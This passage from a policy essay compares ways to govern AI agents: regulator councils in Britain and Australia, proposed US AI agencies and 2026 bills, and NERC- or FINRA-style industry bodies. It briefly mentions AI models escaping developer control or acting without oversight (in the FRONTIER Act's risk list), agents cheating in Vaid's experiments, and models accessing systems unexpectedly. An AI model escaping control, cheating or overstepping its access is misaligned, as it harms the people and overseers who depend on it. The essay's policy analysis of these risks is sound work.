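Australian regulators cooperate on even looser terms. The Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) dates from March 2022 and brings together the authorities for competition and consumer protection, communications, online safety, and privacy. The regulators' heads meet twice a year and senior officials every two months. DP-REG has no financial regulator as a member. Its terms of reference also exclude cyber security, so the spread of a compromise from one agent to another would fall largely outside its work.

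The four DP-REG regulators signed a new *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) in May and June 2026. Under it, a member may share information if it reasonably believes that this would help, the law permits it and the recipient has agreed to receive it. A member may refuse a request for any reason unless another law requires disclosure. Disagreements go to the members' contact officers, then to their managers and finally to the steering committee, and no one above the committee can impose an answer. A member can leave on 14 days' notice.

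DP-REG's priorities for 2026–28 include better systems for sharing information and clearer authority to share it, which suggests that goodwill has not been enough. Still, DP-REG reports that the competition authority recommended in June 2025 that the forum become permanent.

The British forum has lasted six years and the Australian one four, which is decent evidence that regulators will keep cooperating voluntarily on research and advice. But this gives little indication of what a regulator would do if another regulator needed it to act quickly against a supplier liked by the firms it regulates.

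### What a council for AI agents might look like

A council with real responsibility for agents would need a statute and a wider membership. One possible design would combine the British forum's mix of regulators, the FSOC's voting system and the ESRB's rule that authorities must act or explain why they have not. The table illustrates this design and does not describe an actual bill.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
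|---|---|---|
| Finance | Federal Reserve; Securities and Exchange Commission | Bank of England; FCA |
| Competition and consumers | Federal Trade Commission | CMA |
| Personal data | Federal Trade Commission | ICO |
| Communications | Federal Communications Commission | Ofcom |
| Health | Department of Health and Human Services | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency |
| Energy | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Ofgem |
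| Chair, with a vote | Commerce secretary, or a full-time chair confirmed by the Senate | Full-time chair appointed by the technology secretary |
| Advisers without a vote | The Commerce Department's AI testing centre; the federal cybersecurity agency; state regulators | AI Security Institute; National Cyber Security Centre |
| Total votes | 7 | 8 |

Choosing a chair is harder than it was in finance, where the Treasury secretary was an obvious candidate. The Commerce Department houses the American government's AI testing centre, but it also promotes American technology companies. A full-time chair would have fewer competing loyalties but less influence in the cabinet. In Britain, changing the chair every year, as the DRCF does, would give each one little time to learn the job.

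Without new legislation, a vote by these agencies would bind nobody. A statute could allow the council to designate a model provider or agent platform by a two-thirds majority (five votes in the United States or six in Britain). The company would then have to tell the council which essential services depend on it and report serious faults. By a simple majority, the council could recommend a measure to its members, and each would have to adopt it or explain publicly within 60 days why it had not. Members would keep sole authority over the firms they supervise.

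Suppose a designated provider reported that British banks, electricity suppliers and hospitals all ran agents on one model, and that most could not switch to another within a day. The council might recommend that every regulator require a tested fallback. The FCA and the Bank of England could add this to their rules. Ofgem might reply that its suppliers could already do the agents' work by hand. The medicines regulator might reply that it had power over medical devices but not over the software that books appointments, which would put that gap on record for Parliament. The council would have learned who depended on the model, which no member could easily have found out alone, but it still could not order the provider to change the model.

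### Objections

Some agents work in fields that no regulator on the council covers. A logistics company's agent, for example, might reroute thousands of lorries. General-purpose assistants are a harder case because people also use them in regulated fields. Mills reports that about 26% of people surveyed trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, though few know that they would lack the usual routes to compensation. An assistant that only provides information may fall outside the FCA's rules, even if a customer treats its answer as advice.

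Some regulators already cover the whole economy, which partly answers this objection. The ICO's remit includes public bodies and private firms in every sector, and the CMA enforces consumer law across many of them. The CMA can also designate a technology company with entrenched market power in a digital activity and impose rules on its conduct. For the gaps in finance, Mills recommends that the FCA review the use of general-purpose assistants within three to six months and then decide whether to ask the government for wider powers. But the laws that the ICO and CMA enforce concern misused data, unfair treatment and market power. An agent could comply with all of them and still share a fault with thousands of other agents. To close this gap, the council would need its own authority over suppliers, or one member would have to take responsibility for everything the others don't cover.

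Regulators also protect their own authority. Any existing member of the DRCF can block a new member, so one regulator could keep out the authorities for health or energy. In the advice pilot, the members differed over how much risk to accept, and the DRCF acknowledged that its answers were not yet fully cohesive.

Even a regulator acting in good faith may prefer to stay within its own field. Mills considered asking the DRCF or another group of regulators to develop a common protocol for trusted agents across the economy, and thought the benefits "could be vast". But this might have gone beyond the FCA's powers or capacity, so Mills recommended starting with standards for open finance, which lets customers share their financial data with other companies. That was sensible for a financial regulator, but if every regulator did the same, agents could face a different protocol in each sector.

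Defenders of a council can point out that regulators can learn to work together. An evaluation commissioned by the DRCF found that joint work on the pilot had built confidence between regulators, and that staff had become more willing to show one another early drafts. However, the pilot only involved informal advice, mostly to small firms, so the regulators had little to lose by cooperating. Majority voting would remove the veto, and a duty to explain would at least make a refusal visible.

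The last objection is that a council would be too slow. The pilot aimed to give answers within eight weeks (56 days) but took between 93 and 169 days, while agents can act in seconds. Reed and colleagues argue that supervisors can no longer manage risk effectively by reviewing autonomous AI after the event, and a council that had to gather its members before acting would have the same problem.

Mills suggests avoiding this by having authorities agree before an emergency when to escalate an AI incident, who does what and how they communicate. They would test the plan in exercises with foreign counterparts. British financial authorities already have a shared procedure for disruptions across their sector, and it can also cover incidents elsewhere that affect finance indirectly. Such a plan would help most with the kinds of failure the authorities had anticipated.

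For less urgent work, a council without powers could begin sooner than a new agency, since the DRCF needed no legislation. A council that could designate suppliers and demand information from them would have to wait for a statute, as a new agency would.

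## The case for a dedicated AI agency

The argument for a dedicated AI agency is that each member of a council of sector regulators would have its own sector to look after, so a fault shared by banks, hospitals and logistics companies could easily be a second priority for all of them. US consumer finance had a similar problem. Before 2011, seven federal agencies shared the job of protecting Americans who took out mortgages and credit cards. Most of them gave priority to keeping banks sound, and many mortgage lenders had no regular federal supervisor. After the financial crisis, Congress gave most of this work to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which had no other job.

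If thousands of AI agents failed on the same day, a dedicated agency would be accountable, and Congress would know whom to call to a hearing. The agency could also deal directly with the model developer or agent platform and act without first assembling a council.

A single agency would also make better use of specialists. Suppose a government hires 80 people who can test how agents behave in groups. Split evenly among eight regulators, they would form teams of ten that examined largely the same few models. In one agency, some could spend all their time on payments and others on how a security compromise spreads between agents. Sector regulators would still know their own fields better, so the agency would need a working arrangement with them.

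### The American proposals of 2026

In June, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, called for a body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power markets. In September, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out 16 notes, which he called tentative, on the design of a new commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). In November, Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier model company Anthropic, outlined legislation for such companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

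Three bills proposed in Congress, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. In the first week of December, two Democrats and a Republican released a draft of the SAFE AI Act in the House, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. None of the three is law, and any that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the present Congress.

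| Proposal | Form | Main powers | Reach over deployed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein | Commission of about five members | Investigations, company reports, rules, civil penalties and emergency orders; perhaps licences | Undecided; Congress would have to define an "AI company" |
| Khanna | Body like the NRC or FERC | Depends on which model Congress follows | Narrow if like the NRC, wider if like FERC |
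| Amodei | Law for frontier laboratories | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, power to block risky training | Mostly indirect, through the models they run on |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Under secretary in the Commerce Department | Minimum rules for safety plans, licences for private verifiers, incident reports, emergency suspension | Catastrophic acts by a single model |
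| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Government testers inside companies, binding safety standards, power to block release | Developers liable for models' unintended actions |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Licence before a model's release | Mostly indirect, through the licence |

Sunstein would prefer an independent commission to reduce political pressure, but doubts that Congress can still create one after recent Supreme Court decisions. The under secretary in the FRONTIER Act would have less protection from political pressure, since the commerce secretary would appoint them.

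Amodei's plan is mainly about the pace of development and includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. The SAFE AI Act goes further and would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Such measures might prevent dangerous agents from existing, but they would not show how many hospitals depend on agents already in use.

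### Single models or the whole ecosystem

The FRONTIER Act is the clearest example of a bill that regulates powerful models but misses the agent ecosystem. Its duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold the under secretary could raise but not lower. A platform that runs a million agents on other companies' models has no duties as a frontier developer unless it also trains a model above that threshold.

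The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow too. The harm must come from a single incident and involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things:

- helped someone develop or release a biological, cyber or similar weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
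- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The bill covers the worst things one model might do, such as breaking into a bank by itself, but leaves out most of what many agents might do together. Suppose a faulty update makes the agents of 20,000 firms order the wrong goods, at a cost of $100,000 per firm. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the bill's threshold, but ordering the wrong goods is not on the bill's list. A rush by thousands of agents to withdraw deposits is not on the list either, if each agent acts as its user intended.

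An earlier House draft also did not directly cover most companies that deploy AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that states could still regulate deployment under the July bill. A state could therefore act against a platform, but it would see only part of a national system.

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing deployed agents because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give developers a reason to prevent them. But liability usually depends on claims for particular losses, and a hospital that bought an agent might not count as a third party. Liability would also do little to reveal that agents share a dependency before that dependency fails.

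Khanna's second example, FERC, seems a better fit for supervising AI agents as a system than the NRC, which mostly examines reactors one at a time, much as a laboratory tests a model before release. FERC oversees a network in which one company's mistake can cut off another company's customers. After a blackout in August 2003 left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, Congress gave FERC authority to enforce reliability standards on the companies that run the grid. A comparable AI agency could set standards for platforms and require tested fallbacks where too many essential services rely on one model. Sunstein's commission could also do this if Congress wrote its mandate broadly enough.

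### Three ways to divide the work with sector regulators

A hypothetical company sells a purchasing agent to 40 banks and 300 hospitals. The agent chooses suppliers, places orders and pays invoices. After an update to the underlying model, it starts acting on fraudulent emails that give new bank details for suppliers. Over the next month, criminals collect $60 million from the banks and $15 million from the hospitals, and unpaid suppliers start withholding surgical equipment. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would probably not apply, because the losses are far below $1 billion and the criminals, not the model, committed the theft. The rest of this example assumes that Congress has created an agency with authority over agent platforms.

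If the agency leads and the other regulators advise, the company reports the fault to the agency. The agency asks the banking regulators and the Department of Health and Human Services what would happen if the agent stopped. Banks can pay their suppliers by hand for a week, but many hospitals cannot place thousands of orders that way. The agency therefore protects both sectors with one order, which requires the company to restore the previous version for every customer and to hold payments to changed accounts until a person has checked them. If the agency had switched the agent off without consulting the other regulators, it would have stopped the fraud but made the shortages worse.

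This arrangement works only if the agency consults the right people. Sunstein's examples are the secretaries of defense and state and the White House budget director, none of whom regulates banks or hospitals. A draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October would concentrate power further. It would effectively leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop an AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

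The second option is for sector regulators to lead while the agency fills the gaps. Banking regulators can already examine companies that perform certain services for banks, and they can tell the 40 banks to stop paying new accounts, which quickly ends the larger loss. The health department has less power because software that orders gloves and pays invoices is not a medical device. It can warn the hospitals, but the agency cannot give the company an order until it establishes that no health regulator has the necessary power. Meanwhile the hospitals keep losing money, and the company may repair the agent for banks first. This option changes existing law least and suits a fault within one sector, but in this case nobody is responsible for the whole failure at the start.

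The agency and the sector regulators could also hold the same powers, with a rule for resolving conflicts. British competition law works roughly this way. The Competition and Markets Authority shares its powers with regulators such as the FCA and Ofcom, and decides who takes a case when they cannot agree. For agents, a statute might give the AI agency the final decision on models and platforms, and each sector regulator the final decision on what its own firms do. Suppose the banking regulators want the purchasing agent switched off everywhere, while the agency wants it to keep running for the hospitals. Under this rule, the agency can keep the agent on and the banking regulators can forbid banks to use it, without either needing the other's consent.

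Under shared powers, the company could face two investigations and two fines for the same fault unless the statute forbids it. Congress could also create an overlap by accident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, while the FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the Commerce Department. If both passed, the two departments would need to know whose order prevails. If a rule settles that beforehand, shared powers look like the best arrangement for the purchasing agent, because the agency can repair the common cause while each regulator limits the damage in its own sector.

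### The nuclear comparison

Critics of a nuclear-style agency point to the record of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in 1975. No reactor whose owner applied for a licence after that date supplied commercial power until Vogtle 3, in Georgia, in 2023. An agency that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity has a strong incentive to ask for another safety study. Critics expect an AI agency to behave the same way.

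Regulation explains only part of that record. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled dozens of reactors they had ordered. The NRC added to costs, particularly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when it required changes to plants already under construction. But it also licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and companies have finished only two of them. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Regulation helped make new reactors expensive, but the claim that it stopped them is too strong.

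The comparison is most worrying for licensing before release, like that in the MONITOR Act. A utility might accept a wait of several years for a reactor that will run for sixty, but a model that waits a year may be obsolete. The objection has less force against an agency that collects information on dependence and orders repairs, since AI agents can usually stay in use while the agency does this. Congress can also require the agency to count benefits. Sunstein suggests requiring it to weigh costs and benefits when it makes rules, and the FRONTIER Act would judge a developer's precautions by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

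### Would the industry capture it?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase to dismiss Amodei's November plan, Axios reported in December. The charge is that a leading company wants rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller rivals cannot. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mentioned in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn this charge.

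Others suspect Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, described the leaked draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and saw the company's business interests reflected in it. A large company may gain from rules that it can easily meet but that are costly for newcomers, so both suspicions could be right, though neither shows whether a particular rule is good.

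Congress can reduce the burden on newcomers by exempting them. The July FRONTIER Act requires developers to hire an independent auditor each year only if they have more than $50 million in revenue and spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It requires review by a licensed verifier only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

An agency that supervised only a handful of frontier laboratories would be easier to capture than a council, because it would recruit from those laboratories, rely on them for information and lose staff to them. A wider mandate would help, since banks and hospitals that buy agents often want stricter rules for the developers who sell to them. Leaving the laboratories to supervise themselves would hardly cure capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's influence for this reason, but also thinks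 a race among unregulated companies would be likely to produce the worst outcomes.

### The years it takes to become competent

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a useful guide to how long a new agency needs. Congress created it in July 2010, it opened a year later, and its main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014. It had the advantage of taking over staff and powers from older agencies in an established field. An AI agency would have fewer experienced people to inherit, and the field it supervised would change faster.

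The bills handle this delay differently. The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing private verifiers, and the verifiers would still have to be created after that. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that the government must do the checking itself at first, because no independent private market for it exists yet. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. For more than a year, the government could therefore halt a model without yet having the system meant to identify when a halt is needed.

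A testing deadline works only if the agency has enough staff to meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which the government must test each frontier model before release, but the developer may go ahead if the test isn't finished in time. Models could then be released without a completed test whenever the testers fell behind. The institute also notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. That answers the staffing concern for model testing, but mapping how thousands of banks, hospitals and platforms depend on AI would take far more people.

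Zoë Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes that Congress wait for a bipartisan commission's first report, due in six months, before it frames regulation, though some safety reviews would start immediately. A clearer mandate is worth a six-month delay if Congress acts on the report. Waiting until an agency is fully competent makes less sense, because its staff would learn much of what they need by handling reports and investigating real failures.

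A dedicated agency could begin with a register of which essential services run on which models. Compiling it would require legal authority more than expertise in AI. Learning to test how agents interact would take longer, and the agency would have to compete for skilled testers with companies that pay much more. An industry-funded body like FINRA, which polices American brokers, is attractive partly because it could offer higher salaries.

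## The case for an industry-funded body under a public regulator

A good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, according to Thomas (2026) in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Most American civil servants earn less than $200,000. An agency hiring 80 such engineers at that salary would need people willing to give up about four-fifths of their pay. A private body could pay the full $80 million a year and charge the industry for it.

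FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces an industry's rules under a public regulator's oversight. Companies must join and pay for it, and its rules have the force of law. Thomas notes that Congress has used this arrangement for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. The main AI laboratories already have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates how its members manage risk. But an article in Lawfare pointed out in the spring that the forum had no statutory authority, government oversight or compulsory membership, and Elon Musk's xAI did not belong to it.

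The people who build and run agents are usually the first to learn how the agents fail. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging the laboratories' precautions. Industry experts may also be able to revise a technical rule faster than an agency can, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) points out. The public regulator would still approve the rules, hear appeals and punish the body if it neglected its work.

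Thomas also argues that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss the board of a private non-profit. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. But Thomas goes too far in claiming that Congress has never given an ordinary regulator the advantages of a private one. The federal agency that supervises national banks is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale, although it does not pay engineers $1 million.

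### The blackout that made grid standards binding

Electricity companies set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, three years after a blackout in the north-east. Its standards were voluntary for almost four decades.

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the operators did not notice. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Just after 4 p.m. another major line overloaded, and within about seven minutes the failure had spread through eight states and Ontario and shut down more than 500 generating units.

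A joint American and Canadian inquiry found that companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary standards. Its first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory, with penalties. Congress did so in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. FERC, the federal energy regulator, chose NERC to write and enforce the standards, and the first 83 became binding in June 2007. Canadian provinces apply NERC's standards under their own laws.

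### How NERC makes and enforces a rule

Anyone can ask NERC for a new standard. A team of mostly industry engineers writes a draft and publishes it for comment. Transmission owners, power producers, large customers and other groups then vote on it, with weights that stop the biggest group from outvoting everyone else. Under the procedure NERC has used for most of its standards, a draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote. NERC's board then adopts the standard and sends it to FERC. Representatives of NERC's members elect the board, which the statute requires to be independent of the companies that own, run or use the grid.

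FERC can approve a standard or send it back, and it can order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot rewrite the text itself. For example, FERC approved a first version of the rule on preparing power plants for cold weather in February 2023 but told NERC to tighten it, partly because plant owners could too easily excuse themselves by citing technical or commercial constraints. It approved a second version in June 2024, again ordering changes, and a third in September 2025, more than two and a half years after the first.

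Industry voters can also delay a rule that FERC has ordered. In 2024 they rejected a standard meant to stop solar, wind and battery plants from disconnecting during brief disturbances. NERC's board then used a special procedure for the first time to get it through before FERC's deadline.

Six regional organisations do most of the auditing under NERC's supervision. They audit the most important operators at least every three years and others according to risk. When they find a violation they can propose a penalty, which NERC reviews and FERC can change. The maximum is about $1.6 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 100 days could in theory cost $160 million, but the largest actual penalty appears to be the $25 million that Florida Power & Light agreed to pay in 2009 over a 2008 blackout.

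Grid users pay for all this. NERC bills the companies that supply electricity to customers in proportion to the amount they deliver, and those companies pass on the cost. FERC must approve the budget every year. NERC's own share is well over $100 million a year, or about 30 cents for a typical household.

### The grid since 2007

North America has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003. This is encouraging but weak evidence that binding standards work, because the grid also went 38 years without a comparable blackout, from 1965 to 2003, before the standards became binding. The decline in outages caused by trees growing into major lines is better evidence. These outages have become rare now that a binding standard requires companies to keep trees clear of the lines.

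Compulsory standards did not prevent a smaller cascade in September 2011, which cut off about 2.7 million customers in California, Arizona and Mexico. At the time, the regional organisation for the western grid both coordinated the grid's operation and audited the companies on it. In 2014 it gave up the coordinating role and agreed to a $16 million penalty for its part in the blackout. An AI body could face the same conflict of interest if it ran a shared service for agents, such as a registry of their identities, and also audited the service's users.

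The most serious evidence against the model comes from Texas. In February 2011, a cold spell froze power plants there and forced rolling blackouts. FERC and NERC staff recommended better protection against cold, and NERC issued guidance, but no binding rule followed. Ten years later, a more severe storm cut power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas, some for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to it. In a joint report, FERC and NERC found that 81% of the freeze-related outages at generating units occurred at temperatures the units were specified to withstand. NERC's first binding requirements for cold weather took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the first warning.

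The Texas grid also came within about four and a half minutes of a complete collapse, which could have left the state without power for weeks. Operators prevented it by cutting off power to some customers, so the rules for running the grid in an emergency seem to have worked better than the rules for preparing it for one. More than a quarter of the outages came from problems with the natural gas supply, and NERC has no authority over gas wells or pipelines.

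### What agent platforms could borrow

Agent platforms are tightly coupled, like the power grid, so each company has a reason to care about the others' precautions. Grid operators follow the principle that the system must survive the sudden loss of any single major line or generator. A fallback for agents could follow the same principle, so that hospitals can still process appointments and orders if any one model stops working. Auditors could test this by switching off the model for an hour in an exercise.

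Event analysis would carry over too. After a significant disturbance, grid companies reconstruct what happened, and NERC publishes lessons for the rest of the industry. If an update made one platform's agents act on fraudulent emails, its competitors would want to know which safeguard had failed. A company might be more willing to share its logs with engineers it knows than with a government investigator, but the body would still need the power to demand them if the company refused.

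But NERC has a list of the companies it supervises, and a new power line takes years to build. A new agent platform might take a week, and a firm can run agents on its own servers without a platform. Engineers can also calculate how current will flow if a line fails, because the physics does not change. They have no comparable way to predict how agents will behave. In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence in the instructions increased cheating. An AI body would therefore do better to specify results, such as restoring a service within an hour, than to prescribe methods that the next model might make obsolete.

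### FINRA and the SEC

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees more than 3,200 brokerage firms and 630,000 registered people. It writes rules, examines firms and enforces both its own rules and federal securities laws. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules, hears appeals and inspects FINRA. Unlike FERC, the SEC can change the rules directly. Member fees provide most of FINRA's funding. FINRA keeps fines separate from its operating budget and restricts their use (FINRA, 2026), which should reduce the temptation to fine firms to raise money.

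FINRA says its board has 12 seats for public members, 10 for the industry and one for the chief executive. Governors serve three-year terms, with a limit of two in a row. Member firms vote for candidates in their own size class, so the largest banks do not choose the small firms' representative. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) adds that the other governors can end a governor's term immediately if that person no longer fits the seat's category and staying would upset the board's required balance.

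The public majority on FINRA's board traces back to 1996, when the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had policed the Nasdaq market inadequately and that Nasdaq traders had exercised undue influence. The SEC then required substantial independent representation. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats. FINRA argues that the original conflict ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that the change would bring more expertise to the board. The audit committee would keep its public majority.

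FINRA may be right about Nasdaq, but its request shows that a safeguard against capture can be renegotiated decades later, after the scandal that prompted it has faded from memory. It also shows the value of a public regulator, since FINRA cannot make the change without the SEC's approval.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict FINRA has been. FINRA can label a firm with a bad disciplinary record "restricted" and make the firm set money aside. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA labeled no firms in the first year it had this power. Firms may have improved to avoid the label, or FINRA may have been reluctant to use it.

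### The two plans for AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. Companies would submit a model for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in cyber attacks, biology and deception, using benchmarks it developed with government agencies and national laboratories. Submission would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Independent technical experts would sit on the board, and the industry would fund the body.

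Hassabis had spent months building support, and he told Axios that he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised the plan.

Three days later Bloomberg reported on a similar plan that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The article, which Claims Journal published as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), describes an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Wall Street and the AI companies would help set its standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it.

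| | NERC | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Treasury's reported plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervises | Companies that own, run or use the high-voltage grid | Brokerage firms and their staff | Frontier models before release | Safety of frontier models; kinds of test unclear |
| Public regulator | FERC, in the US | SEC | Federal government | SEC, in a role still undefined |
| Who pays | Electricity users | Member firms | AI industry | Unclear |
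| Participation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Voluntary, later compulsory | Unclear |
| Checks daily operations | Yes | Yes | No | No sign of it |

Both AI plans call for vetting models before release but not for monitoring agents in use. They would therefore miss dependence that builds up after release, as would most of the proposals in Congress. NERC and FINRA spend most of their effort on companies that are already operating. The AI plans copy FINRA's funding and its relationship with the SEC, but omit the continuous supervision that would make a FINRA-style body useful for a population of agents.

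The Treasury plan was reportedly still under consideration in early September, and there has been no public sign since then that the administration has adopted it. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord instead. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country will stick to self-regulation.

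The accord now has deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed in early December to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that they are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, including controls meant to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. The accord could produce useful audits of individual companies, but it has no public regulator that can reject weak standards or punish companies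 that ignore the standards.

### Five unresolved questions

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom have held senior AI posts in the US government, think a body inspired by FINRA could be a reasonable choice. But in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, they say its success depends on five questions that the July plans left open.

| Question | Difficulty | Their answer |
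|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would pay the body that judges them, as bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies before 2008 | Use only non-industry money to define "safe"; let companies fund shared testing tools; have public-interest institutions run the tests |
| National security | Tests could uncover dangerous secrets, and access to every laboratory would attract spies | Set up a small group with security clearances and separate public, confidential and classified results from the start |
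| Legitimacy | Allies may distrust an American industry body, and the public also worries about jobs, privacy and inequality | Reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect money for studying effects on rights |
| Access and talent | Companies decide what outsiders may test, and employ most of the experts | Tie several years of funding to guaranteed access; make evaluation a stable profession |
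| Measurement | No settled method exists, and systems change after a test | Certify processes and continuous monitoring; describe early results as provisional |

Thomas proposes a different way to keep the body independent. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and each new governor would need majority support from both groups. A levy on companies that sell computing power would replace direct payments from the laboratories, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. For example, a 0.1% levy on $100 billion of computing sales would raise $100 million.

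Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a board's make-up alone can protect independence, and FINRA's request in November supports that doubt. They propose keeping industry money entirely away from the people who define safety. That would be a stronger safeguard, but they don't say who would fund those people instead. Thomas's levy seems easier to sustain, and Congress could combine the two proposals by giving the levy's proceeds to a separate standards office.

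Thomas would secure access through law instead of contracts. Membership would be compulsory for developers whose models reach the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, and staff would audit them from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them, a less generous approach to legitimacy than reserving seats for allies. Thomas expects countries to recognise one another's tests eventually.

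How the body handles measurement matters most for deployed agents. If it certified continuous monitoring, it would have a reason to look at what happens after release. The Cato Institute suggests that accredited evaluators could keep monitoring models once they are in use. However, this monitoring alone would not show who relies on a model.

### Self-regulation as one part of the system

Graham Steele, a former assistant Treasury secretary, accepts a role for self-regulatory organisations but rejects them as a substitute for wider public regulation. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) also worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

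The 2008 crisis supports this argument. Lehman Brothers' brokerage arm belonged to FINRA, but FINRA's job was to supervise brokers. Congress later gave the FSOC the job of monitoring the whole financial system. The natural gas failures in Texas also support the argument, since an industry body has no authority over suppliers in another industry.

Thomas's replies deal better with capture than with this gap in coverage. The public regulator, not the companies, would decide who must join, because established firms could otherwise set the membership rules to suit themselves. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the regulator could impose its own, and it could punish companies directly if the body did not. Thomas also expects companies to want rules enforced against their rivals. That is plausible when one laboratory fails a safety test that another passes, but less so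 when they all share a fault and strict enforcement would cost every member money.

These powers combine those of FERC, which can ask for a standard on a given subject, and the SEC, which can rewrite one. The Constitution may also require them, because American courts limit how far Congress can hand government power to private bodies. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. A strong public regulator would make an AI body easier to defend in court, but each extra review would reduce the speed that makes the model attractive.

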